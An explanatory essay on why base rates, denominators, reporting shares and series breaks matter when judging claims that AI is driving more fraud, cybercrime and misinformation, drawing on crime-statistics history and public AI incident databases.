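# Base rates for judging claims that AI is causing more or new cyber, fraud and misinformation incidents

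## What is a base rate, and why does a claim about AI need one?

A base rate is how often a kind of event normally happens, before anyone considers a suspected cause. Epidemiologists need base rates to tell an outbreak from a typical winter, and insurers need them to set premiums. Since generative AI came into wide use, police forces, security companies and journalists have reported that it is driving a surge in cyberattacks, scams and false content. These are claims about an increase, so testing them requires estimates of how often such incidents happened before and how often they would have happened without AI.

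The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has taken complaints from the public since 2000. The 2025 edition is the first with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and the section covers 22,364 complaints with losses of about $893 million. These figures can't establish a rise, because the FBI published no matching count for 2024. Its table comparing three years of complaints by crime type has no row for AI. A higher figure in the next edition would allow a comparison, but part of the increase might only reflect complainants and analysts getting used to a new category.

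### Incident, exposure, baseline, counterfactual

An incident is an event that caused or nearly caused harm and that someone could count under a stated definition. Counting "AI-powered attacks", for example, requires deciding whether a phishing email with machine-corrected grammar qualifies, and whether one email sent to 10,000 people is one incident or 10,000.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, measured, for example, in people, payments, messages or miles. The base rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure over a stated period, such as frauds per 1,000 adults per year. In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, the political scientist Eric Jardine (2015) compares an imaginary town of 1,000 people that has 100 violent crimes a year with an imaginary city of 100,000 people that has 1,000. The city has ten times as many crimes, but a resident's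 chance of suffering one each year is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 in the town.

A baseline is the estimated level, trend and normal variation of a series, against which analysts compare a new figure. Last year's figure alone is not enough because it doesn't show the trend or normal variation. For example, losses reported to IC3 rose by 26% in 2025, but they had risen by about 64% in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

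The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without AI. Nobody can observe it, but analysts can estimate it by carrying the baseline forward. The estimate will be poor if something else changed in the meantime, such as a new payment app or a police campaign against scam call centres. For cybercrime, even the baseline is in doubt. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argued that policymakers cannot describe empirically how secure the digital world is, let alone say which of their policies work.

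### How an event becomes a number

A fraud has to pass through several hands before it appears in an official table, and cases drop out at each step. The following product describes the path:

**recorded incidents = exposure × true rate per unit of exposure × share detected × share reported × share recorded under the label**

The share detected is the fraction of incidents that anybody notices. The share reported is the fraction of detected incidents that someone brings to the body keeping the count. The share recorded under the label is the fraction of reports that end up in the category of interest, such as "AI-related". Criminologists call the incidents that never reach the official count the dark figure.

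Only exposure and the true rate determine how many incidents happen. A change in any of the three shares produces a measurement artefact, which is a change in the recorded numbers caused by how people find, report or classify incidents. The incidents themselves may be as common as before.

Because the factors multiply, small changes compound. If each of the five rises by 15%, the count doubles (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), although the risk per unit of exposure has risen by only 15%. Michael Santoro, a professor of management who advises a project on classifying AI incidents, writes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, detection may be better, or deployment may have doubled. An analyst can't determine which of these happened from the count alone, and needs outside information about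 the other four factors to infer anything about the true rate.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the shares of victims who notice and report fraud can affect the count of complaints. Imagine a country of 50 million adults in which 2 in every 100 fall victim to fraud each year, making a million frauds. Four in five victims realise what has happened, and one in ten of those complains to the police. The table shows the first year and two alternative versions of the second.

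| | Year 1 | Year 2, if more victims report | Year 2, if more victims mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (adults) | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| True rate per year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Share detected | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share reported | 10% | **13%** | 10% |
| Fraud complaints | 80,000 | 104,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of complaints that mention AI | 2% | 2% | **6%** |
| "AI-related" complaints | 1,600 | 2,080 | 4,800 |

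In the first version of year 2, reporting rises from 10% to 13%, perhaps because the police have launched a better website. Total complaints and AI-related complaints both rise by 30%, while the number of frauds stays at one million. If reporting had stayed at 10%, it would have taken 300,000 more frauds to produce the same count. A change in reporting can also hide a real increase. If fraud rose by 30% while reporting fell from 13% to 10%, the number of complaints would not change.

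Reporting rates this low are plausible. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) put true losses at over seven times those reported to the FBI. On that estimate, victims report only about one lost dollar in seven, so if they became even a few percentage points more willing to report, recorded losses could rise sharply without any increase in crime.

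In the last column, fraud, reporting and scammers' use of AI are all constant. The only change is that victims have read about voice cloning in the news and now mention it, and AI-related complaints triple. This effect could also affect the FBI's figure, because its "AI Related" tag means only that the complaint contains a reference to artificial intelligence. The FBI also says that many victims do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved, so the tag probably misses a large number of cases. A count can be too low in any given year and still rise too steeply, because victims are becoming more aware of a practice that was already common.

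Detection varies in the same way, sometimes within a single dataset. Carmakers in the United States must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and that cars' ability to send crash data to the manufacturer varies widely between companies. A manufacturer that detects more of its cars' crashes can therefore look more dangerous than one that detects fewer.

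### Three claims that need different evidence

"AI is behind the rise in scams" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often defending different ones.

The weakest claim is that **AI was used**. An incident is AI-enabled if somebody used AI in it, whether or not the AI made a difference. The evidence comes from the case itself, such as a recording of a cloned voice, a scammer's chat logs, or account records from an AI company, so no base rate is needed. A base rate becomes relevant when the claim is about a proportion of cases, such as "a third of scams now use AI". The analyst then needs a representative sample of scams and a way to detect AI that doesn't rely on the victim's impression.

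A much stronger claim is that **AI increased the number of incidents, or their severity**. For this to be true, the incidents, or some share of the harm, must be AI-caused, meaning that they would not have occurred without AI. Testing the claim requires comparing all the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without AI. A count of AI-enabled incidents is not enough, because criminals switch to AI for crimes they would have committed anyway. Suppose a gang used to write its own scam emails and cheated ten people a month, and now has a chatbot write them and still cheats ten people a month. The monthly count of AI-enabled incidents has risen from zero to ten, though AI caused none of them.

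Losses involving AI are easily mistaken for losses added by AI. The Consumer Federation of America wrote that AI-enabled fraud, which it described as measured for the first time, "added another $6.3 billion" in losses. That figure is close to the result of multiplying the FBI's AI total by the same factor of seven. But the FBI attaches its AI tag to complaints already filed under fraud, extortion or some other crime type, so the AI losses are part of the overall total. The tag doesn't show whether AI made that total larger.

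Even a careful comparison may fail to detect a real effect. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and arrived at roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the central figure is right, an AI-driven rise of 20% would add about $100 billion, enough to cross thresholds at which some AI companies say they would consider further safeguards. GovAI concluded that the existing data are too incomplete to detect such a rise directly. So the lack of a visible jump in the global figures is weak evidence against an AI effect, just as a jump in complaints is weak evidence for one. AI also helps defenders, so total damage could even fall while the number of AI-enabled attacks grows.

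Lastly, somebody may claim that **the incident was new in kind**. Supporting this claim requires specifying the new feature and actually searching earlier records without finding it. Frequency doesn't matter, because one case is enough. Dan Geer, a security researcher, wrote in a column for the computing association USENIX (2015) that before the Nimda virus of September 2001 nobody had seen a virus with more than one method of attack, and Nimda had five. That is true only if the search leaves out worms, because the Morris worm of 1988 had already spread by several routes. But if worms don't count as viruses, it is debatable whether Nimda does.

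### The denominator problem

A rate needs a denominator, and most uses of AI lack a good one. Santoro calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

Base rates are easiest to calculate for self-driving cars. Dividing crashes by miles driven gives a rate that can be compared across companies or years. Santoro regards this as the one AI domain where the problem of missing denominators largely does not exist, though the public data are slightly worse than that suggests. When NHTSA first released its crash reports, it cautioned that it had not adjusted them for miles travelled or vehicles deployed, because manufacturers held those figures and did not report them to the agency. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) was still urging NHTSA to require standardised reporting of miles. Everybody agrees that miles are a sensible unit, and the remaining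 obstacle is getting companies to report them.

There is no agreed unit for deepfakes (synthetic video, audio or images that imitate real people). Santoro lists some candidates: the number of synthetic files generated, the number of people exposed to them, or the number of settings in which one could do harm. No registry tracks any of these. The choice of unit matters a great deal. In a hypothetical year, deepfake frauds double, while the number of synthetic files grows tenfold and the number of people who encounter them grows by half. The fraud rate then falls by 80% per file but rises by a third per person exposed.

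Both rates are right, but they answer different questions. The rate per file describes how dangerous a typical deepfake is. It is a bad guide to whether AI has caused more fraud, because AI also produced the surge in files, and dividing by the number of files removes the effect we want to measure. For that purpose, the denominator should be something largely unaffected by AI, such as the number of adults or bank payments. Then, if scammers use AI to send ten times as many messages, the extra victims raise the rate.

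Earlier arguments about cybercrime had the same problem. Jardine took counts of vulnerabilities, attacks and costs from 2008 to 2014 and divided them by measures of the internet's size, including users, domains and data flows. In more than 30 comparisons, the rates consistently gave a more favorable picture than the raw counts. For instance, the number of new software vulnerabilities grew, but more slowly than the internet. Similarly, the criminologist Michael Levi reviewed police and survey data from eight developed countries and territories and found that online fraud had risen substantially, but less than online shopping and comparable activities. Growth in exposure can therefore account for much of an alarming trend. However, some of Jardine's denominators make the trends look too favorable. Streaming a film at higher resolution adds to data flows without creating new opportunities for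 fraud, and almost any count will shrink when divided by a quantity that grows so fast.

A rate with a reasonable denominator can still mislead if the makeup of the population changes. Eric Jardine (2017), in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, argued that some worsening trends in cybersecurity may conceal improvement, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose 90% of people bank cautiously and face a 1% yearly risk of fraud, while the other 10% trade cryptocurrency and face a 10% risk. The overall rate is 1.9%. The next year both risks fall by a tenth, to 0.9% and 9%, but traders now make up 30% of the population. The overall rate rises to 3.3%, even though each activity has become safer.

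In his column replying to Jardine's 2015 paper, Geer accepted the case for using rates instead of counts. But he objected that nobody can list everything that might go wrong in a tightly connected system, so the estimate of opportunity may be badly off. He also pointed out that losses in such systems have fat tails, meaning rare events can be large enough to dominate the total. A rate of incidents per user counts a stolen password and the shutdown of a hospital network as one incident each, so it can fall for years while total damage grows, if the few largest incidents are getting larger.

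## What have crime statisticians learned about counting unreported events?

Police forces can count only the crimes they learn about, just as the FBI can tag only the complaints it receives. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, described a long dispute about uncounted crimes, known as the dark figure. "Realists" wanted figures that captured as much of the real crime as possible, while "institutionalists" thought crime had a valid meaning only in terms of organised, legitimate responses to it.

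The sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel had gone further in 1963. According to the course notes *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics*, they argued that counting deviant acts is itself a social process. A researcher who analyses official crime rates is therefore studying how police officers and clerks produce the rates, and may learn little about how often people break the law.

In its strongest form, this argument would make official counts worthless as evidence about crime. Biderman and Reiss concluded, more practically, that when judging any new way of finding hidden crime, which crimes it selects matters more than how much it finds. They applied this to surveys too, since survey staff also have to decide what qualifies as a crime. A new hotline for AI scams, for example, would bring in cases the police had missed, but mostly from people who had heard of the hotline and already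 suspected AI.

### Two counts of the same crimes

Local police departments in the United States have reported the crimes they record to the FBI since 1930. Since 1973, Census Bureau interviewers have also asked a sample of households about crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police. This victimisation survey is now called the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS). According to *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2011–2020* (Morgan and Thompson, 2022), it covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households, and each household is interviewed every six months for three and a half years.

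For the survey's first 15 years, the two counts moved in opposite directions. An article in The American Prospect from the early 1990s compared the rates:

| Change in rate, 1973 to 1988 | FBI, from police records | Victimisation survey |
|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | +85% | −10% |
| Robbery | +21% | −19% |
| Rape | +53% | −30% |

The survey also helped explain the gap, because interviewers asked victims whether they had gone to the police. Victims said they had reported 53% of aggravated assaults and robberies in 1973–74 and 57% in 1987–88, too small a change to explain much of the gap. The share of reported assaults that police recorded changed far more. In 1973 victims said they had reported about 861,000 aggravated assaults, and the police recorded 421,000, or 49%. In 1988 victims said they had reported 940,000, and the police recorded 910,000, or 97%. Reported assaults rose by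 9%, while recorded assaults more than doubled. If the police had still recorded only 49% in 1988, they would have counted about 460,000.

The survey itself was partly responsible for the rise in violence recorded by police. Its first results confirmed that the police were missing a great deal of crime, and the Justice Department responded with a major effort to improve police records. Departments formalised their rules, bought computers and had officers spend more time on paperwork. The police then recorded a larger share of crime, so anyone who looked only at their figures saw a wave of violence. O'Brien (1996), in *Police Productivity and Crime Rates*, compared the two sources up to 1992 and also concluded that changes in police agencies had created the upward trend.

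This explanation depends on the survey's own errors staying roughly constant. Interviewers did not try to reach homeless people, and respondents said very little about domestic violence, so the survey understated the level of violence throughout. But if interviewers learn of the same share of assaults every year, say half, the percentage changes are still right.

Murder counts provide a partial check on other crime figures, since murder is hard to conceal and the police rarely ignore it. The FBI recorded 17 aggravated assaults for every murder in 1960, 29 in 1980 and 43 in 1987. Better hospitals could account for some of this, because an attack is recorded as an assault instead of a murder if the victim survives. But according to The American Prospect's article, attackers were also using more powerful guns, and better medicine can hardly explain why recorded robberies and rapes also rose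 relative to murders. From 1973 to 1988, the murder rate fell by about as much as the survey's rates for robbery and assault.

Even murder counts are imperfect. *Crime Statistics 2022* (Lohr, 2023) notes that the FBI's homicide estimates increasingly differ from those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC defines homicide more broadly, but the FBI may also be missing some cases. Lohr suggests linking records in the two datasets to see which deaths appear in only one.

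Unlike American police records, which had exaggerated a rise in crime, those in England and Wales exaggerated a fall. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) reported that police figures and the Crime Survey for England and Wales had been diverging for a decade. Both showed crime falling, but the police figures fell faster, apparently because officers were recording a smaller share of the crimes people reported. Sir Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee that there had been concern about a lack of regular audits since 2007–08.

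### Three breaks in official series

A series break is a point where a definition, source or procedure changed, so the figures before and after it can't be compared. Breaks can be large, and their dates are sometimes public, but a chart without footnotes will show a break as a change in crime.

In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics label, its mark of quality, from police-recorded crime in England and Wales. Later that year, Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) finished an audit of all 43 police forces, in which inspectors examined over 8,000 reports of crime (HMIC news release, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*). HMIC's full report, *Crime Recording* (2014), estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences.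 Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong.

Inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation and found relatively little, though several forces admitted that pressure to meet targets had affected recording in the past. HMIC mainly blamed weak supervision and officers' poor knowledge of the rules. In a letter to Dilnot, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2015), John Pullinger, the National Statistician, postponed applying to have the label restored. Its annex reported that the gap between the survey and police records had begun to narrow, a sign that recording was improving.

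Better recording raises the count. If the police went from recording 67% of reported violence to recording all of it, recorded violence would rise by 49% with no increase in assaults (1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.49). Willingness to report can matter even more. Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?* pointed out that the Crime Survey's estimate of sexual offences was ten times the number in police records. Since the police failed to record about a quarter of the sexual offences reported to them, these figures imply that they never heard about eight or nine in every ten. Perfect recording would have increased the count by about a third. If every victim had also come forward, the count would have been ten times as high.

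Until October 2015, the headline estimate from the Crime Survey for England and Wales left out fraud and computer misuse, a category that includes hacking and viruses. The Office for National Statistics then added questions about both. In the year to September 2016, the first full year of the new questions, it estimated about 3.6 million frauds and 2 million computer misuse offences, alongside 6.2 million of the crimes that the survey already covered. Including these offences, which were already happening before the survey asked about them, almost doubled the total to 11.8 million. The late start also limits the survey's use for studying AI, because it provides only about seven years of data on these offences before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and interviewers worked by telephone for part of that time because of the pandemic.

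A change in recording also makes police figures for fraud harder to compare over time. Recorded fraud rose by 34% in the year to September 2013, and the police chiefs' association, ACPO, attributed part of the increase to a new centralised recording system.

For decades, most American police departments sent the FBI monthly totals for a few categories of crime. In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting these and required a detailed record of each incident, which many departments weren't ready to provide. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) reports that the share of the population covered by reporting agencies fell from about 95% in 2020 to about 65% in 2021. If the missing departments were typical, a simple tally of crimes would have fallen by almost a third even if crime hadn't changed. The FBI fills such gaps with estimates, but a change in coverage this large can still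 affect the yearly rates. The FBI later accepted monthly totals again, and coverage was back to 94% by 2023.

The following year the two American counts disagreed sharply. The FBI reported that violent crime fell by 2% between 2021 and 2022, while the survey showed a rise of 75%. Both figures featured in the 2024 presidential campaign. The 75% excludes simple assault, the most common and least serious kind of violence. With simple assault included, the survey's rate rose by 42%, from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people. The Bureau of Justice Statistics noted that the 2022 rate was not statistically different from the 2018 rate of 23.2.

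Timing explains part of the remaining gap. Interviewers ask about the previous six months, and the published rate for a year covers the interviews held in that year, so many assaults from late 2021 were counted in the 2022 rate. When Lauritsen and Lopez sorted serious violence by the date it happened, the 2021 rate rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000, which made the 2022 increase much smaller. Small changes in a low rate also produce large percentages, since going from 3 to 4 per 1,000 is a 33% increase and going from 10 to 11 is only 10%. Falling response rates and changes to interviewing during the pandemic may also have contributed, though Lohr considered it unclear by how much.

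The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2024) argued in *The UCR vs NCVS Conundrum* that the two sources differ mostly for 2020 and 2021, and that both put violent crime in 2022 far below its level in the 1990s. Lauritsen and Lopez also found that the long-term trends are similar. An effect of AI would be harder to detect because the claims concern changes over the last few years, and over periods that short even two large, well-funded national systems can show crime moving in opposite directions.

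### Errors that come from asking victims

Victim surveys don't rely on police reports, but they do depend on memory. The first large ones, run for a presidential commission in the 1960s, found that being a victim is infrequent and usually not very memorable (Biderman, 1967, *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence*). People forget some incidents and misdate others. One dating error, called telescoping, is placing an old event in the recent period that the interviewer is asking about.

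A hypothetical group of 1,000 people suffers 20 thefts from July to December and another 20 from January to June. At the start of the following July, an interviewer asks what has happened to them in the past six months.

1. They forget 4 of the 20 recent thefts, leaving 16.
2. They mention 6 of the older thefts as if they had happened since January. The count is now 22, which is 10% too high.
3. If the interviewer also visited in January and kept a list, any theft already on it can be left out. This is a bounded interview. Suppose the January list includes 5 of the 6 misplaced thefts. The count falls to 17.

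Bounding removes most of the telescoping, but it doesn't recover the thefts that people forgot, so the final figure is too low. For decades the American survey used a household's first interview only for bounding and excluded it from the estimates. It now includes first interviews, with a statistical correction.

A one-off poll about AI scams has no earlier interview to serve as a boundary, so telescoping can produce a false trend in any crime that has only just appeared. In the first poll, there are no older cases to misplace, so the people in the example would report 16 incidents. Six months later there are older cases to misplace, so they would report 22, a 38% rise even though the crime is exactly as common as before.

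Repeat victims can also make survey estimates unstable. Suppose that 30 people in a sample each report one incident, and one more person reports 60 similar ones. That person accounts for two thirds of the total of 90. To steady its estimates, the Crime Survey for England and Wales long counted at most five incidents in a series of similar ones, which would reduce the total in this example to 35. But the cap also hid much of the harm to the people who suffer most. In 2019, the Office for National Statistics replaced it with higher limits that vary by type of crime, and recalculated earlier years to avoid another break in the trend. Counting online crime also requires deciding whether a romance scam with 40 payments is one incident or 40.

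The largest errors occur when researchers convert survey answers into money. Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, worked through the arithmetic in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, and each dollar of claimed losses adds $200,000 to the national estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. The table adds that claim to an invented sample in which 20 of the 1,000 respondents lost $500 each.

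| | 20 victims | The same 20, plus one claim of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated victims nationally | 4.0 million | 4.2 million |
| Median loss | $500 | $500 |
| Mean loss | $500 | $2,857 |
| Estimated national loss | **$2 billion** | **$12 billion** |

The estimated number of victims and the median loss hardly change, but the estimated national loss is six times larger. If the $50,000 claim appeared only in the second of two annual surveys, losses would appear to have grown sixfold. The claim could be true, exaggerated or a typing error, and nobody checks. Such mistakes don't cancel out, because a respondent can overstate a loss by any amount but can't understate it by more than its full value.

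The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, put identity theft losses for 2004 at $47 billion. Its estimate for 2006 was only $15.6 billion, but the one for 2008 was $54 billion. In the 2006 survey of 4,917 people, staff had discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion. One claimed a loss of $999,999 from "theft of intellectual property". With both answers included, the 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, close to the other two. The apparent fall and rise in losses may therefore have depended on how staff treated a few questionnaires.

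These problems are worse for rare crimes, because even a large sample may contain very few victims. Florêncio and Herley calculated that one survey of 4,000 people based its phishing estimate on about three victims. If victims are five times as likely as others to answer a survey about fraud, the estimated rate will be about five times too high. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% routinely make things up, as many as half of the reported cases could be invented.

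Florêncio and Herley concluded that cybercrime surveys are so biased that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". That seems fair for most of the loss totals they examined, but too harsh for estimates of how many people fall victim, at least when the sample is large and the response rate high. They also suggested comparing the mean loss with the median and distrusting the total if the two are far apart. In one set of complaints to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575. The $893 million in losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025 averages about $40,000 per complaint. Without a median, we can't tell whether that is a typical loss or whether a few very large cases raised the average.

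### How news coverage can make a crime wave

In late 1976, newspapers and television stations in New York began reporting a wave of attacks on elderly residents. The story ran for about seven weeks and reached national television. The sociologist Mark Fishman, who was observing a local television newsroom at the time, compared the coverage with police statistics in a study published in 1978. The statistics made it doubtful that a crime wave had taken place.

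Fishman's explanation was that the number of stories rose because the threshold for a story had fallen, which could happen without anybody lying. Editors look for themes that connect separate events, and they watch what their competitors run. Once "crimes against the elderly" had become a theme, a mugging that would not have been news in September was worth reporting in November. Other newsrooms then took each report as confirmation that the theme was real. Journalists got their cases from the police, who could keep the story going by passing on more of them.

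Fishman's case was not unusual. *The Impact of a Crime Wave*, an article in the *Law & Society Review*, argued that crime waves are always public phenomena and may reflect how the media and police report crime rather than a real increase. Loo's *Creating a Crime Wave* studied 1994, when Americans named crime the country's most important problem for the first time since polling began. Crime was falling at the time, but an unprecedented burst of news coverage had preceded the change in opinion.

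Journalists can also make a rise look more alarming by leaving out the denominator or choosing a convenient starting year. In 1990, newspapers across the United States ran front-page stories on a Senate committee's prediction that murders would reach an all-time high. The American Prospect noted that the population would also reach an all-time high, and that the projected murder rate was no higher than in most of the 1970s. Almost every big American city had become much more dangerous since 1960, but not much had changed since 1970 or 1975.

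News stories are poor evidence of a trend. Coverage can follow a real increase, and murders did rise in the late 1980s. But coverage also affects what victims put in their complaints, so it can distort better evidence. A wave that began in the media can appear in official counts a year later, and reporters may then cite those counts as confirmation.

### What carries over to AI incidents, and what does not

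The 1973–1988 comparison worked because the two counts depended on different people. The same approach can be used for AI. If complaints about AI scams double while a survey with unchanged questions shows no increase in fraud, changes in reporting and labelling are the first explanations to check. If both rise, the increase is less likely to be an artefact, though news coverage could still influence both complainants and survey respondents. Linking individual records, as Lohr proposed for homicides, would also show how many events two AI incident databases have in common.

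Analysts should also list every change in forms, definitions and participating organisations before examining the trend. When an agency introduces an AI category, it can apply the new definition to a random sample of older complaints to get at least a rough figure for earlier years. If the old records don't contain enough information for that, an interrupted time series, which compares the level and slope of a series before and after a given date, can help estimate the size of the break.

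Some features of online crime have no good equivalent in burglary or assault. Many offenders are abroad, and local police may never arrest them. Researchers can learn about street attackers from arrests and victims' descriptions, but a person cheated by email usually has no idea who did it. National counts can also change when offenders switch targets. If a gang stops calling Britons and starts calling Australians, British fraud falls and Australian fraud rises, but the gang does just as much harm.

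Attempts are an almost meaningless unit when they can be automated. The American survey counts attempted robberies and verbal threats along with completed crimes, which is reasonable because each one requires an offender to confront a victim. A phishing campaign can make ten million attempts in an afternoon. A total that combined attempts with completed frauds would mostly measure how many messages criminals had sent and how many of them the filters had caught.

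The hardest incidents to count are those that victims never notice. Surveys can find crimes that people knew about but did not report, which account for most of the assaults missing from police records. But an employee may not know that their password was stolen, and someone who believed a fabricated news report may not know it was false. Many of the targets are also companies, which household surveys don't cover. To find these cases, investigators have to examine a sample of computers, accounts or messages, whether or not anybody has complained.

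## What do AI incident databases count, and can trends be read from them?

Public databases of AI incidents hold thousands of entries, and their monthly totals have risen steeply. Most entries come from news reports, the same kind of evidence that suggested a wave of attacks on elderly New Yorkers in 1976. Whether the totals show a rise in harm depends on how events are added to the databases and whether that process has changed.

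### How an entry is made

Human editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collect published reports and group those about the same event under one incident number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an eligible incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An entry can therefore rest on an unproven accusation, or describe an event that hurt nobody, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

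The editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. That could count as one incident or as one per family, and nobody can say exactly when it started. For disinformation, one entry covers a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, while another covers all of Russia's alleged use of generative AI to spread disinformation in Latin America.

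People also choose the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, which covers more than harmful events. By contrast, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to group news stories that seem to concern the same event. The event may be an incident or a hazard, meaning something that could lead to harm. An AI system then writes a summary and an explanation of why the event qualifies.

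Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM in *Whose Risks Count?* (September 2026). They removed AIM reports that described no actual harm, merged duplicates and were left with 9,001 incidents since January 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these. The other 6,129 came from AIM, so a chart of the combined total mostly shows the output of an automated news monitor.

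Delays in recording incidents also make trends hard to read. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and when a database recorded it, the median delay was 117 days, and for a quarter it was over 485 days. Charting incidents by recording date therefore puts many in the wrong year, while charting them by start date usually shows a fall in the latest months because some incidents from those months haven't been recorded yet.

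### What the MIT tracker shows

The best-known trends come from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts AIID incidents into categories with the help of a language model. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have made up a growing share of incidents each year since 2022, and so has false or misleading information. The share that people caused intentionally has risen since 2021, while the share attributed to systems that lacked capability or robustness has fallen. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

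Most of these figures are shares, and a category's share can rise even when its count does not. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year, 20 of them scams. The next year, journalists cover self-driving cars less, and the number of other incidents recorded falls from 80 to 40. Scams rise from a fifth of the total to a third, though the database still records only 20.

The tracker shows that reported AI incidents have shifted from malfunctions towards deliberate misuse. This could be because criminals are using AI more, or because reporters have become more interested in criminals who use it. Misclassification is probably a minor source of error, because when Allmendinger and colleagues had language models classify incidents, the results agreed closely with a human coder's. The larger uncertainty is which events reach the database.

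### Six filters between an event and an entry

An event has to pass six filters to appear in one of these databases:

1. Detection: somebody notices the harm.
2. Attribution: somebody realises that AI was involved.
3. Recording: the victim, company or police force writes this down.
4. Disclosure: somebody makes it public.
5. Capture: an editor or a piece of software finds the report.
6. Scope: the event meets the database's inclusion rule.

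Small changes in the share of events that pass each filter compound, as they do for fraud complaints. In a hypothetical case with six filters, if the share passing each one rises from 50% to 60%, the number of database entries roughly triples without any increase in scams.

Companies seldom disclose their own AI incidents. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues linked to companies filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the companies themselves reported 33, or 1.7%. Laws that require incident reports are still narrow, and regulators often don't have to publish what they receive. Attribution is often incomplete even for recorded incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents, 3,828 involve malicious use, and 1,706 of those have no organisation listed as the provider or deployer of the AI system.

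According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), databases built on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harms. For example, the press would cover a voice-cloning fraud that costs a company millions, but probably not ten thousand people losing $200 each to a chatbot, unless an agency published a total. Even then, the database may record all of those losses as one entry.

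Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels because a stable bias cancels out over time, as it would for assaults that a victim survey always misses. But the filters that determine which incidents get recorded have probably not been stable. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave criminals a new tool, and it also gave editors, reporters and victims a reason to look for AI. Both changes raise the count from about the same date.

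The count also depends on whether an analyst adds up entries or the harms described in them. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025, a rise of at least 5,000-fold. Nine of the 2025 entries described six individual cases and three safety tests. Almost all of the increase in cases came from the other three, which were composite entries. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so most of the increase may reflect the company's decision to publish a number.

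### Vendor statistics logged as incidents

Automated collection can record a rise in online discussion as a rise in crime, an error that a human editor might catch. In March 2026, Flashpoint (2026), a company that sells threat intelligence, announced a 1,500% surge in "AI-related illicit activity". The figure was based on mentions of AI in illicit online discussions, which rose from 362,000 to more than 6 million between November and December 2025. The OECD's AIM logged the announcement as an incident titled *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware*. AIM's AI-generated summary refers to a "1,500% surge in AI-enabled cybercrime".

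So the company's headline described a count of discussions as a count of activity, and the database then listed it as a count of crime. Criminals may well have been planning more AI-enabled attacks, but a sixteenfold rise in a single month could also come from reposted messages, automated accounts or a change in which forums the company monitors. Even if every mention was genuine, people can discuss a tool far more often without committing more crimes.

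A second entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations*, has a similar history. Check Point (2026), a security company, reported that organisations experienced an average of 1,968 cyberattacks a week in 2025, 70% more than in 2023, as attackers made increasing use of automation and AI. The average includes attacks made without AI. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the report was nevertheless classed as an incident because AI systems "directly led to these harms".

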